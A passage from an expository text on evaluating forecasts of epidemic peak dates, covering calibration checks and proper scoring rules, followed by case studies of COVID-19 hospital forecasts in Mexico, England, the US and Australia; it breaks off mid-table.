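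A wide prior also means that many of the simulated epidemics look nothing like the current one. In *Posterior SBC*, Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) therefore start from the posterior for the real data. The modeller draws parameters from this posterior, simulates new data with them, refits the model to the real and simulated data together, and ranks the drawn values among the new posterior draws (*Simulations in Statistical Workflows*, 2025).

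Every version of the test simulates epidemics from the model's own equations. Talts and colleagues stress that the test does not show whether the model is rich enough to describe reality.

### Checking the fit to past data

A posterior predictive check, like the one King and colleagues made on their Ebola model, compares counts simulated from the fitted model with the real counts for the same days. For a peak forecast, it is useful to compare the change in growth over the last ten days. If only five of 1,000 simulated series slow down as much as the real one, the model is probably missing something that has begun to end the wave.

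Failing such a check is more informative than passing it, because the modeller has already fitted the parameters to the same data. In the Spanish lockdown example, an epidemic about to peak and one that confinement would never stop looked so alike in the data that a model predicting either could pass.

### Coverage, histograms and sharpness

The rest of the tests compare forecasts with what happened next. Suppose two forecasters give these probabilities for the week of a peak:

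| Forecast | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |

Both forecasts have their median in week 3, so a test that uses only the error of the median date cannot distinguish them. *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting* evaluates peak timing this way, using signed and absolute errors. These errors are easy to understand, but they don't measure calibration.

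Coverage tests whether peak forecasts are calibrated. Over many forecasts, 90% intervals should contain the peak about 90% of the time. Because the forecasts use whole weeks, an interval often holds more or less than the intended probability. In A, weeks 2 to 4 hold 80% and all five weeks hold 100%, so no symmetrical interval holds exactly 90%. The observed coverage should be compared with the probability the forecaster actually gave the interval.

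CDC's influenza forecasting challenge, FluSight, also checks individual probabilities by grouping all forecasts with a probability of, say, 10–20% and counting how often they were right (Lutz, Huynh and colleagues, 2019, *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health*).

The probability integral transform (PIT) uses the whole forecast distribution. It is F(y), the probability that the forecast gave to a peak on or before the actual date y. If the forecasts are calibrated, their PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the forecast is for whole weeks, F rises in steps, so the forecaster picks a random value within the step for the actual peak week. For A, F rises from 0.7 to 0.9 at week 4, so if the peak comes that week, the PIT is a random number between 0.7 and 0.9.

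A U-shaped PIT histogram means that too many peaks fell in the tails of their forecast distributions, so the forecasts were overconfident. A hump-shaped histogram means that the forecasts were underconfident. If most PIT values are high, peaks came later than forecast.

*Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics* (Rumack, Tibshirani and Rosenfeld, 2022) points out that an even histogram does not prove a forecast is good. A forecaster who gives the historical distribution of peak weeks every winter will be calibrated in the long run without looking at the current season. With the past influenza peaks that Osthus and colleagues used, the resulting 95% interval would be about 16 weeks wide. Forecasts should therefore also be sharp, meaning that their probability is concentrated on few dates. Sharpness is an advantage only if the forecast is calibrated. B is sharper than A, but that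 is a fault if the peak comes in B's most probable week only half the time.

### Scores for a peak date

A scoring rule combines calibration and sharpness in one number. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the week y in which the peak occurred:

log score = ln p(y)

Higher is better, and the maximum is 0. The ranked probability score compares cumulative probabilities. If F(k) is the forecast probability of a peak by week k, then

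RPS = Σ (F(k) − O(k))², over all weeks k

where O(k) is 0 before the peak week and 1 from then on. Lower is better. If the peak comes in week 4, A's cumulative probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 and 1 are compared with 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, which gives 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.49 + 0.01 + 0 = 0.60.

| Actual peak | Log score, A | Log score, B | RPS, A | RPS, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 2 | −1.61 | −∞ | 0.60 | 1.01 |
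| Week 3 | −0.92 | −0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Week 4 | −1.61 | −2.30 | 0.60 | 0.81 |

B gets the better result on both scores if the peak comes in week 3, and A does if it comes in any other week. So even if A's probabilities are exactly right, B will score better in 40% of waves.

Both scores are proper, so forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe. Some plausible scores lack this property. If the score were p(y), a forecaster who believed A's probabilities would expect to score 0.26 by reporting them and 0.40 by claiming to be certain of week 3.

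The two scores penalize bad misses differently. B gave week 2 no chance, so if the peak falls in that week, B's log-score penalty is infinite and later successes can't offset it. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, note that FluSight avoided this by cutting the log score off at −10, which makes the score improper. A zero probability may also mean only that none of 1,000 trajectories happened to peak in that week. Forecasters can avoid zeros by spreading a small probability, perhaps 1%, over all the weeks.

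The ranked probability score penalises a near miss less than a wide one, which is often reasonable for planning. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count, with means of 60 and 80, when the outcome is 190. The first gets the better log score because it is more spread out. The second does better on a score that accounts for distance, and they argue that a hospital forecasting its bed needs might also prefer it, because its 95% quantile was 128 beds, compared with 118 for the first.

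Many forecasters publish only a median m and some intervals. The score for an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α is

IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the interval, or 0 if y is inside)

The weighted interval score combines K such intervals with the median:

WIS = [½ |y − m| + Σ (αk/2) × ISk] / (K + ½)

For example, if a forecast has a median of 20 January and an 80% interval from 10 to 30 January, and the peak comes on 4 February, the interval is 20 days wide and misses the peak by five days. Its interval score is 20 + 10 × 5 = 70, and the forecast's weighted interval score (WIS) is (½ × 15 + 0.1 × 70)/1.5, or about 9.7 days. With many evenly spaced intervals, the WIS approaches the continuous ranked probability score.

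Some waves will not have peaked by the end of the forecast window. Leaving them out of the evaluation would favour forecasters who always predict early peaks, since only early peaks would count. If the forecast includes an "after the window" category, the log score can treat it like any other outcome. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) deals with this problem for events in general.

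### FluSight's peak-week target

CDC has asked forecasters to predict the peak week since its first influenza challenge in 2013–14. That target used outpatient visits. According to Lutz and colleagues, CDC added the peak week of national influenza hospitalisations as a target in 2017–18.

Under CDC's rules for 2025–26, the peak week is the week with the most laboratory-confirmed influenza admissions, nationally or in a state, Washington DC or Puerto Rico. If two weeks tie for the highest count in a place, CDC does not score that place's peak-week forecasts. Teams keep submitting after they think the peak has passed, and can then give a single week a probability of 1. FluSight is running again in 2026–27, and CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) lists 43 groups that contributed to its combined forecast of weekly admissions in early December.

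Until the 2018–19 season, FluSight scored peak-week forecasts by taking the logarithm of the total probability they gave to the actual peak week and the weeks on either side. This tolerant version of the log score was meant to reward forecasts that were accurate enough for practical purposes, and it was also less sensitive to later corrections in the data.

Bracher (2019), in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score*, proves that this score is improper. For each week t, let q(t) be the average of the forecast's probabilities for that week and its two neighbours:

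q(t) = [p(t − 1) + p(t) + p(t + 1)]/3

The tolerant score is then

ln[p(y − 1) + p(y) + p(y + 1)] = ln q(y) + ln 3

so it is the ordinary log score of a blurred forecast, plus a constant. The ordinary log score is proper, so forecasters do best when the blurred forecast matches their beliefs. To achieve this, they have to submit something narrower than they believe.

In Bracher's simplest example, a forecaster thinks that weeks 3, 4 and 5 are equally likely. An honest forecast has an expected score of −0.27, but claiming to be certain of week 4 guarantees a perfect score of 0. In another example, a forecaster believes that week 2 has a probability of 60% and spreads the rest over the following four weeks. The forecast with the best expected score gives week 3 about 91%, week 5 about 9% and week 2 nothing, even though the forecaster considers week 2 the most likely.

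The tolerant score reverses the ranking of forecasts A and B. If the peak comes in week 4, A scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 and B scores a perfect 0, even though B gave that week only a 10% chance.

When Bracher altered real forecasts from Los Alamos National Laboratory for the 2016–17 season in the same way, their average tolerant score for the peak week rose from −0.48 to −0.43. The gain is small, and Bracher strongly doubts that any team gamed the score on purpose. But teams often tune their models to the score used to evaluate them, so they could have made their forecasts too narrow without noticing. Bracher recommends ranking forecasts by a proper score and reporting a more intuitive measure beside it, which keeps most of the tolerant score's advantages.

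### Too few independent peaks

A hospital that forecasts daily admissions for a year can check its forecasts against 365 outcomes, but each wave has only one peak. Even if the peak forecasts for a few waves were all correct, that would be weak evidence that they are calibrated.

With 20 independent peaks, calibrated 90% intervals contain 15 or fewer of the peaks about 4% of the time, so a count of 15 is a reasonable sign of overconfidence. But a forecaster whose "90%" intervals really contain the peak 75% of the time still has a 41% chance of getting 16 or more right. An evaluator using the usual 5% threshold needs about 70 independent peaks to have an 80% chance of detecting that the true coverage is 80% instead of 90%.

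Adding more places helps less than it seems to, because neighbouring places share viruses, holidays and weather, and often peak together. If the forecasts for n places all have the same correlation ρ between their misses, they provide about as much information on coverage as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. For 50 states and a correlation of 0.3, that is about three.

Weekly updates add little independent evidence about calibration because they forecast the same peak. Rumack and colleagues studied 27 influenza forecasters over nine seasons, 11 locations and 29 weeks, which gives 2,871 forecasts of the peak week for each forecaster. These forecasts concern only 99 peaks, and one of the 11 locations is the whole country, which contains the other ten. All the peaks come from nine winters. To account for this, an evaluator can leave out or resample whole seasons when estimating the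 uncertainty of an average score.

Forecasts made after the peak can also distort the results, because they are easy to get right. FluSight therefore scores only the weeks in which a forecast is useful. For forecasts of when the season starts, Lutz and colleagues describe a cut-off six weeks after the start.

### Using only what forecasters knew at the time

Evaluators often get more peaks by generating the forecasts a model would have made during past waves. This is a fair test only if each forecast uses the data as published on the day it would have been made. *A collaborative multiyear, multimodel assessment of seasonal influenza forecasting* (2019), by Reich, Brooks and colleagues, identifies the poor accuracy of real-time data as a major obstacle to prediction. Testing on corrected data removes that obstacle and makes a model look better than it would have been in real time. The *season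 summary 2025* from Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, measures this effect by running the same forecasts on both versions of the data.

Later information can enter an analysis in less obvious ways. In *Sequential Bayesian analysis of time-varying transmission in stratified epidemic renewal models*, Temfack and Wyse (2026) update their estimates for Ireland day by day, but correct for weekday reporting patterns with weights calculated from the last 16 weeks of the series. The early estimates therefore depend on later counts. Temfack and Wyse acknowledge this and note that a real-time version would recalculate the weights each day. They were estimating transmission, but the same shortcut would be a flaw in a test of peak forecasts. Priors can also contain later information, as with the influenza peaks from later seasons and the German limits on transmission that researchers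 set after seeing the whole wave.

Hindsight can also bias the choice of which forecasts to evaluate. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* reports that coverage of weekly admissions was lowest on 30 December 2023, when admissions peaked. We should expect some drop even from perfect forecasts, because a count chosen for being the highest is more likely than usual to lie above its interval. Evaluators can avoid this bias when checking forecasts of the peak date by choosing the forecast dates in advance rather than counting back from the known peak.

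### Correcting forecasts from past errors

If past forecasts show a consistent pattern of errors, a forecaster can correct new forecasts. In *Forecasting seasonal outbreaks of influenza*, Shaman and Karspeck (2012) did this for New York City. They ran an ensemble of simulations from a compartmental model, adjusted the ensemble to new data each week, and took the most common peak week as their prediction. In past seasons, predictions tended to be more accurate when the simulations agreed more closely on the peak week.

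A forecaster can therefore turn the spread of a new ensemble into a probability by looking up earlier forecasts with a similar spread and a similar time to the predicted peak. If 70% of them were right to within a week, the new prediction is given a 70% probability of being that accurate, whatever share of the simulations supports it. Slides by Shaman, published by IRI (2016), a climate research institute at Columbia University, describe this as using the past relationship between spread and accuracy to calibrate real-time forecasts.

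In a forecast dated 19 December 2012, Shaman (2012) reports that accuracy stopped improving once the logarithm of the ensemble's variance fell below about 2.5 to 3. If the logarithms are natural, that is a standard deviation of roughly four weeks, and closer agreement among the simulations did not justify more confidence. Shaman also did not know whether to use the past record of the city, the region or the whole country, and published estimates from all three.

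By the last week of 2012, 63% of the forecasts for 108 cities were accurate to within a week. The group found that the national record was the best guide to how reliable these forecasts were, probably because single cities had too few past seasons. Predictions that the peak had already passed were wrong more often than expected from the record. The national record covered 115 cities but only seven seasons, so it contained much less independent evidence than its size would indicate.

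A forecaster can also correct the ensemble itself. *Aggregating forecasts of multiple respiratory pathogens supports more accurate forecasting* describes influenza forecasts in which researchers adjusted the starting numbers of susceptible and infected people until the spread of the near-term trajectories matched the observations. This adjustment may not correct the predicted peak date, because near-term forecast errors give little information about how many people the wave can reach.

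Rumack and colleagues use past PIT values instead. Let G(x) be the share of past forecasts whose PIT was at most x. The corrected forecast is

F*(y) = G(F(y))

Suppose past forecasts each gave a date by which the epidemic had a 75% chance of peaking, but only half of the epidemics had peaked by their dates. If a new forecast gives a 75% chance of a peak by 20 January, the correction lowers that chance to 50%.

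This correction improved the log scores of nearly all 27 influenza forecasters for forecasts one to four weeks ahead, but of only about three-quarters of them for the peak week and other seasonal targets. Rumack and colleagues explain that late in a season the peak is already known, so forecasts give one week a probability near 1 and the PIT values cluster around 0.5. Underconfident forecasts produce the same pattern, so the method corrects for it by narrowing the forecasts. Applying that correction to forecasts made before the peak makes them too narrow. To limit the problem, the researchers learn each correction from forecasts made within three weeks of the same calendar week in other seasons, but the peak has passed by then in some years and not in others.

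Recalibration also can't add much to forecasts that are already nearly calibrated. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) notes that the possible gain in log score depends on how far the PIT values are from uniform, so a small improvement does not show that the recalibration method is weak.

All these corrections assume that the next wave will produce the same kinds of errors as earlier ones. Rumack and colleagues improved average scores with as few as two past seasons of data, but the disease was familiar and each season covered 11 locations. In the first wave of a new disease, a hospital has no errors of its own from earlier peak forecasts. It could use errors from another region only if the same model had made forecasts there before the peak.

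## Mexico, 2020: published peak dates and what followed

The team behind the Mexican model published peak dates, each with a range, while the first wave was still growing. Six reports from April and May 2020 show how these dates changed as new data arrived. The first is *Modelo C3* (2020), by the model's three authors, Capistrán Ocampo, Capella Kort and Christen Gracia. The other five, beginning with *Modelo ama* (2020) three days later, kept the format under a new title. The authors belonged to the COVID-19 response group of CONACYT, Mexico's national science council.

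### Six dates for the Valley of Mexico

The Valley of Mexico is the metropolitan area around Mexico City and has about 22 million people. For this area the reports list the following medians, with ranges in brackets:

| Report | Peak date | Hospital beds at the peak | Intensive-care beds at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 April | 5 May (27 April–9 May) | 9,182 (3,042–15,786) | 1,660 (532–2,994) |
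| 29 April | 6 May (29 April–12 May) | 9,813 (4,983–15,065) | 1,785 (879–2,835) |
| 4 May | 8 May (1–12 May) | 9,087 (4,629–12,082) | 1,647 (822–2,223) |
| 7 May | 8 May (4–11 May) | 8,178 (5,561–11,336) | 1,476 (990–2,083) |
| 15 May | 7 May (3–9 May) | 7,668 (5,824–9,730) | 1,379 (1,037–1,769) |
| 21 May | 5 May (2–7 May) | 7,560 (6,252–9,399) | 1,359 (1,118–1,707) |

The median peak date stayed between 5 and 8 May, and its range narrowed from 12 days to five. The median number of beds fell by 23% between 29 April and 21 May.

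Each report used cases reported up to seven days earlier, so the 26 April forecast extended 16 days past its last data. On 15 May, Capistrán Ocampo and colleagues put the peak at 7 May, using data up to 8 May. The last two rows therefore estimate a peak that, according to the model, had already passed, and their narrow ranges are little evidence of how well it could forecast. The reports also don't give the ranges' probability level, so there is no stated figure to compare their coverage with.

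### Cities with wide or moving ranges

The other cities had far fewer cases, and some of their dates were much less stable.

| Report | Monterrey | Guadalajara | Acapulco | Toluca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 April | 30 June (14 April–9 July) | 28 March (25 March–30 July) | 23 May (14–30 May) | 3 June (18 May–13 June) |
| 29 April | 22 June (4 June–2 July) | 31 July (21 April–2 August) | 22 May (12–29 May) | 1 June (17 May–10 June) |
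| 4 May | 9 July (1 May–11 July) | 10 June (29 May–17 June) | 23 May (15 May–1 June) | 28 May (20 May–6 June) |
| 7 May | 25 June (8 June–5 July) | 13 June (1–20 June) | 21 May (13–29 May) | 28 May (20 May–4 June) |
| 15 May | 22 June (9–29 June) | 14 June (5–19 June) | 21 May (16–26 May) | 31 May (24 May–9 June) |
| 21 May | 19 June (11–25 June) | 19 June (11–26 June) | 20 May (16–24 May) | 1 June (27 May–5 June) |

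In Acapulco and Toluca, the median peak dates moved by less than a week and the ranges narrowed. In Monterrey, the median published on 4 May lay outside the range published three days later. Guadalajara's median went from late March to the end of July and then to June within eight days. Its forecast of peak beds rose from 93 (38–400) on 29 April to 1,736 (880–2,556) on 4 May, and the two ranges don't overlap.

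Monterrey's range of peak dates on 4 May extended from ten weeks before the median to only two days after it. With so few cases, the fit apparently allowed both a small outbreak that was nearly over and slow growth into the summer. The range may end so soon after the median because the simulations stopped in mid-July, in which case trajectories still rising then would count as peaking on about the last day.

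Nineteen areas have a peak forecast in both the first and the last of the six reports. In 18 of them, the median peak date in the last report falls within the range given in the first, and in Cuernavaca it falls one day outside. The bed forecasts were less stable. The median rose in 17 of the 19 areas, typically by about 60%, and in Cancún, Guadalajara and Pachuca it ended above the original range.

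The same model and assumptions produced all the reports, so their agreement is not evidence of accuracy. For example, all six put Villahermosa's peak between 24 and 27 April. By 15 May the city's counts were rising again after two weeks of decline and stability, and the team noted that the model did not fit this possible resurgence. The 21 May report gave a peak date of 27 April with a range of only five days, although the model still did not fit the increase.

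### What the dates refer to

According to a footnote in every report, the team took the peak date from the graph of confirmed infections. Most confirmed cases in Mexico were people arriving at hospital, so the date is close to the peak in arrivals rather than in occupied beds. With the model's lengths of stay, the lag formula for a broad wave puts the bed peak seven or eight days later. The published dates of 5–8 May imply that beds would be fullest between about 12 and 16 May, with intensive care peaking at the end of that period. Readers could easily miss this because the tables list the number of beds directly below the date.

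The reports don't make clear whether the ranges come from the peaks of individual trajectories or from the peaks of quantile curves. A note in the first report refers to the height of the median's peak, which suggests that the team read at least the heights off a median curve. Every median date lies inside its range, which must happen if both come from a list of trajectory peaks but can also happen with separate curves. In their June 2020 paper, Capistrán and colleagues state that the model can give probabilistic forecasts of the peak date, but they don't describe the calculation. If they used quantile curves, the ranges are not probability intervals for the date.

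The recorded bed counts also don't measure quite the same thing as the forecasts. The comparison file, which Capistrán Ocampo and colleagues described on 4 May, lists patients with severe acute respiratory infections in hospitals that had a COVID-19 service, a broader group than confirmed COVID-19 patients. It also records patients by the hospital's location, though some came from elsewhere. The team suspected that this affected the counts in Toluca, where intensive care held more patients than the model predicted, and in Cuautla, whose patients probably went to nearby Cuernavaca.

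### How officials used the dates

In early May, the newspaper El Universal reported that President Andrés Manuel López Obrador expected the peak in the Mexico City area between 6 and 8 May. The deputy health minister, Hugo López-Gatell, gave 6–10 May and said the forecast had moved from 6 May to 8 May. Those two dates match the medians in this team's forecasts of 29 April and 4 May. The article does not name the model, but the match makes this team's reports the likely source. Capistrán and colleagues also thank López-Gatell for his comments on the model.

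The officials' ranges were narrower than the team's. The team's 4 May report gave a range of 1–12 May. López-Gatell's range covered five of those days, and President López Obrador's covered three. López Obrador also described 6–20 May as the most critical stage and said infections might start to fall only from 20 May, which sounds more like a two-week plateau than a three-day peak.

López-Gatell presented the peak's move to 8 May as a gain and said the curve was flatter than the one forecast on 29 April. The reports provide little support for this. The two-day shift is small next to a range of nearly two weeks, and the median number of beds had fallen by only 7%. A few days of new data could produce a change that small without any change in transmission.

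Less than two weeks later, on 18 May, Mexico City's head of government, Claudia Sheinbaum, said the number of people in hospital in the metropolitan area would peak at nearly 8,000 in late May or early June, according to Vocero's *Sheinbaum* (2020). She called the figures estimates and scenarios, not an exact science, and said they depended on continued distancing. Her date was later than the federal ones partly because she was talking about hospital patients. But even after adding a week for the lag, the team's forecasts put the bed peak in mid-May, about two weeks before hers. The two forecasts were much closer on the number of beds.

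Capistran and colleagues mention the press controversy over their assumed population size, but they don't describe the critics' arguments.

### What happened after early May

Checking the published dates would mean comparing 5–8 May with the peak in the final, smoothed counts of confirmed cases by date of hospital visit or symptom onset, and mid-May with the peak in recorded beds. Neither of the team's papers gives the peak date of any of these series for the Valley of Mexico, so the error in days is still an open question.

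The papers agree that the forecasts overstated the number of occupied beds, but not on the timing. In June 2020 the team wrote that its bed curves were shifted to later dates, and in 2021 that they were shifted to earlier ones. Both statements could be true, since the first paper used data up to April and the second up to July. The 2021 paper attributes the errors to parameters, especially lengths of stay, that the team had deliberately set high. Longer stays would raise the number of occupied beds but also delay the bed peak, so they cannot explain a curve that was shifted earlier.

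The wave did not follow the single rise and fall in the forecasts. To reproduce it, Capistran and colleagues later had to let the effective population in their model grow on "relaxation days". Many cities needed one such day around 10 May, when families gather for Mother's Day, and another in early June, as the national lockdown eased. Their later curve for Mexico City has three bumps. Even if confirmed cases reached a local maximum in early May, people who expected a steady decline afterwards were misled.

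### Possible causes of the errors

Late reporting probably made many of the April forecasts too low, which would explain why the forecast number of beds later rose in 17 of 19 areas. In Tijuana, the estimate of beds at the peak rose from 773 on 7 May to 922 on 21 May, although the model placed the peak around 20 April in both reports. In the later report, Capistrán Ocampo and colleagues warned that confirmed cases in Tijuana and Mexicali were arriving up to 17 days late instead of the usual seven, which could make the forecasts unreliable. Rising transmission could also have increased the estimates in cities that had not yet peaked.

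In the Valley of Mexico, by contrast, the forecast peak became lower and moved slightly earlier after 4 May. Lengthening delays can cause this, but a real slowdown would have the same effect.

The assumed population size had a more direct effect on the Valley's date. The reports included the lockdown of 22 March, and the June 2020 paper mentions one further change in early April for Mexico City. After that the model held transmission constant, so a growing wave could turn only when it ran short of susceptible people. With the whole population susceptible and the June values for severity, the number of people who could ever need a bed was

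21.9 million × 0.05 × 0.04375 ≈ 48,000

Each admission therefore represented about 457 infections. The 26 April report forecast a peak of 827 new confirmed cases a day, equivalent to at least 378,000 infections a day, or 1.7% of residents. Capistran and colleagues treat the effective population size as a proxy, so they do not claim that this many people caught the virus. But the limit of 48,000 admissions still determined when the forecast curve would peak.

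The team's later estimates would allow a higher limit, but a higher limit would have raised the forecast number of beds, which was already too high. Underestimating the population therefore cannot be the only problem.

Changes in behaviour fit the evidence better. If transmission was lower than the model assumed and then rose as people resumed contact, the wave would have been flatter and longer. At the peak of new infections, Rt is close to 1, so a small increase in contacts can restart growth. On 18 May, Sheinbaum said people had relaxed their precautions over the previous weekend.

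None of the six reports used data recent enough to show the effect of Mother's Day. With the model's average delays, people infected on the holiday, 10 May, would have reached hospital around 19 May, but the data for the 21 May report ended on 14 May. A forecaster could have known the date of the holiday in advance, but not how many people would visit their families. The range for the peak date should have included that uncertainty, but it was narrowest just before behaviour changed.

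### The authors' evaluation of their bed forecasts

Capistran and colleagues tested the model on Mexico's 32 largest cities, using 45 days of data to forecast the next 45. They report that the forecasts gave sensible upper bounds on demand for hospital beds in 28 cities (87.5%) and for intensive care in 24 (75%). They also describe all the forecasts as "timely", meaning that the forecasts came before occupancy reached its maximum. Planners could therefore have had the forecasts in time, but this result does not show whether the predicted peak dates were right.

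Checking demand against an upper bound only catches forecasts that are too low. A bound of a million beds for every city would always hold. A more realistic forecast can also pass if two errors cancel out. Suppose that peak demand across cities is log-normally distributed, with a median of 100 beds, and exceeds 150 in one city in ten. A forecast with a median of 140 and a 90% upper bound of 150 is much too high and much too narrow, but its bound holds in exactly 90% of cities. Checking the forecast median reveals the problem, because demand exceeds it in about one city in seven instead of half.

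The same objection applies to the Mexican forecasts, because the team had chosen parameters that would overestimate demand. The 87.5% could reflect both an upward bias and ranges that were too narrow. To separate the two, an evaluator would need to know how often demand exceeded the median and how often it fell below the lower bound.

The intensive-care result casts doubt even on the upper bound. If the bound was the 90th percentile, the highest the team plotted, it should have failed in about three of the 32 cities, but it failed in eight. If the cities' errors were independent, eight or more failures would occur only about 1% of the time. The cities shared a lockdown, a virus and a set of assumed hospital stays, so their errors were not independent and the evidence is weaker than the 1% figure suggests. Still, the forecast was designed to be too high, so it should have failed in even fewer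 than three cities.

### The case for erring high

Capistran and colleagues admit that they could have chosen parameters that gave more accurate forecasts. They decided against it after seeing the pressure on hospitals in Spain and Italy early in the pandemic. An underestimate could leave a city without enough intensive-care beds, so they argue that decision-makers prefer a sensible upper bound.

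This is a good reason to prepare more beds than the median forecast, but it doesn't require a biased forecast. If being one bed short costs cs and leaving one bed empty costs ci, the planner minimises the expected cost by preparing enough beds for demand to stay within capacity with probability

cs / (cs + ci)

If a missing bed is nine times as bad as an empty one, the planner should use the 90th percentile of the forecast. This gives the right safety margin if the forecast is calibrated. But if the modeller has already raised every percentile by an unknown amount, the planner adds a second margin without knowing the size of the first. Sheinbaum described a planner's safety margin when she said that the city was preparing 2,200 more intensive-care beds, which would probably not be needed.

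Forecasters cannot err on the safe side with the peak date. If the date is too late, a hospital may be unprepared when demand arrives. It may also release staff and beds while admissions are still rising if the date is too early.

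## How hospital forecasts have performed near peaks

Few published tests score the forecast peak date. Most compare forecast counts with recorded ones day by day, and near the peak, timing errors barely change those scores because the curve is flat there. For example, if a wave is bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 15 days and a forecast puts its peak one week late, the forecast count is only 10% too low on the true peak day, but 44% too low 15 days before it and 43% too high 15 days after.

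### EpiBeds in England

Overton and colleagues tested EpiBeds with two-week forecasts from the 1st and 15th of each month between April and December 2020. The model held transmission constant from the day of each forecast. Its 90% intervals contained 77% of observed values overall: 80% for occupied beds and for deaths, 76% for admissions and 73% for intensive care. Overton and colleagues did not score forecasts of peak dates.

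Average performance obscures how the forecasts did at turning points. English hospital admissions peaked on 1 April, the date of the first forecast. Its 90% interval included both growth and decline in the epidemic. Lockdown had begun about a week earlier, and admissions lag infections by about ten days, so the data reflected almost none of the lockdown's effect.

By 15 April admissions had been falling for two weeks, but the forecasts were still too high. The EpiBeds model could not fit all four of its data series at once, and it underestimated how far transmission had dropped. Overton and colleagues suspect the causes were poor early estimates of length of stay, a changing mix of patients and inconsistent records. The model's compartmental structure was a handicap here because it requires admissions, beds and deaths to follow from a single epidemic, so a fault in one series can distort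 the forecasts of the others.

The forecasts were reliable from then until the summer and captured the autumn rise. In September and October, infections shifted from younger to older people, and the model predicted too many intensive-care patients and too few deaths. The forecast of 1 December missed the trend completely. England's second lockdown ended the next day, and the more transmissible Alpha variant was spreading.

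When the team knew policy was about to change, it often sent scenarios with different values of Rt to the health service alongside the forecast.

### One forecast from the Mayo Clinic

*A Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Stochastic Spatiotemporal SIR Modeling and Prediction* (Storlie, Rojas and colleagues, 2021) describes a Bayesian SIR model used by the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. The model has a separate transmission rate for every day in each of 3,109 counties. Rates in neighbouring counties and on successive days are correlated, so estimates for places with little data also draw on data from their surroundings. The model assigns each hospital a share of the patients from the counties around it. Patients can enter intensive care directly and can return there from a ward, two routes that EpiBeds leaves out.

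The main test is a forecast from 1 November 2020, when cases in the Midwest were rising quickly. Storlie and colleagues plot it against the number of ward and intensive-care patients in Rochester, Minnesota, up to 3 March 2021. The median and most of the trajectories were very close to the actual numbers. A second forecast from the same day, which treated the whole state as one hospital, also came close to the actual rise and fall. The team reports that many other models predicted a much larger surge.

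If that is right, it is an impressive result for a four-month forecast. But the only evidence is graphs for a single date, which the model's developers picked after the wave. They don't report scores, coverage or the error in the peak date, and they give no figures for the rival models. The Mayo Clinic had updated its forecasts daily at six sites since April 2020, so the developers could have scored hundreds of them.

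The model may have avoided predicting runaway growth partly because its daily transmission rate follows an autoregressive process, in which departures from the local average tend to fade. Unusually fast growth in October therefore does not continue all winter in the forecast. A model for California uses the same process, and a more careful evaluation there shows the strengths and weaknesses of this approach.

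### California's good average and bad December

O'Dea and Drake (2022), in *A semi-parametric, state-space compartmental model with time-dependent parameters*, fit the Californian model by maximum likelihood, so it is not Bayesian, though it is closely related to the models that are. Transmission depends on vaccinations, how much time people spend at home, and a random walk that accounts for everything else. The share of infected people who enter hospital can also drift over time.

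The researchers made forecasts for weekly forecast dates from 29 June 2020 to 26 April 2021, using only the data published by each date. For hospital admissions, they forecast each day up to 28 days ahead. They compared their weighted interval scores with those of two forecasts from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions from many teams. These were a naive baseline and an ensemble that took the median of the teams' forecasts.

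The model beat the ensemble on admissions at all 28 horizons, though only slightly at seven and eight days. It consistently beat the baseline on cases and deaths, and its scores there were often close to the ensemble's. Part of the model's advantage on admissions probably comes from accounting for the drop in admissions at weekends, which the ensemble apparently did not do.

O'Dea and Drake also had some hindsight, because they built their model after the wave and set the size of its random steps by trial and error, whereas the ensemble's forecasts were made in real time. The admissions data only became available in November 2020, so that comparison is based mainly on one winter wave.

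The forecasts were worst while admissions were rising, when hospitals most needed to know how many patients were coming. On 14 December, even the 2.5% quantile of the admissions forecast was far above the highest number of admissions California ever recorded. But the model's forecasts for late January and February, when admissions were falling, were narrow and accurate.

The way the model projects transmission explains both results. It estimates the gap between the transmission rate β and the removal rate γ, then shrinks that gap by about 6% a day, so that it halves every 11 days. O'Dea and Drake found that this worked better than holding β constant, mainly because forecasts overshot the peaks by less. They suggest that people and governments tighten precautions when the epidemic grows and relax them when it shrinks, which keeps Rt near 1.

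This assumption also largely determines the peak date. As β approaches γ, Rt approaches the susceptible share, which is below 1, so every such forecast eventually peaks. If Rt is 1.2 today and we ignore further infections, growth stops after about 14 days if 85% of people are still susceptible, and after about 26 days if 95% are. These two cases are hard to tell apart from early hospital counts.

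The forecasts also left out uncertainty about how the transmission rate, β, would change. O'Dea and Drake suggest adding this, and think that including it may be one of the ensemble's strengths. When a forecast uses a single future path for β, an error in the latest growth rate shifts the whole forecast, and the interval is too narrow to include the actual outcome.

### Australia's late turns

Tobin, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *A modular approach to forecasting COVID-19 hospital bed occupancy*, evaluate the forecasts that Australian decision-makers received each week between March and September 2022. The forecasts covered ward and intensive-care beds in all eight states and territories and extended 21 days ahead. The period included two Omicron waves, the first caused by the BA.2 lineage and the second by BA.4 and BA.5.

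The system takes trajectories of future cases from an ensemble of up to four separate models, then simulates how those cases pass through hospital. It does not model infection itself. The chances of admission and intensive care for each age group come from recent case data. Approximate Bayesian computation then selects 1,000 simulations that match the number of occupied beds over the latest seven days. The usual starting tolerance was 10% for wards and 20% for intensive care, or ten beds if that was larger, and the program loosened it if too few simulations matched.

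Across the country, forecasts tended to be too low shortly before a peak and too high after it. A forecast that runs late produces exactly this pattern, as in the bell-shaped example above. New South Wales, the most populous state, shows how it arose:

| Period in 2022 | What happened to ward occupancy | What the forecasts predicted |
|---|---|---|
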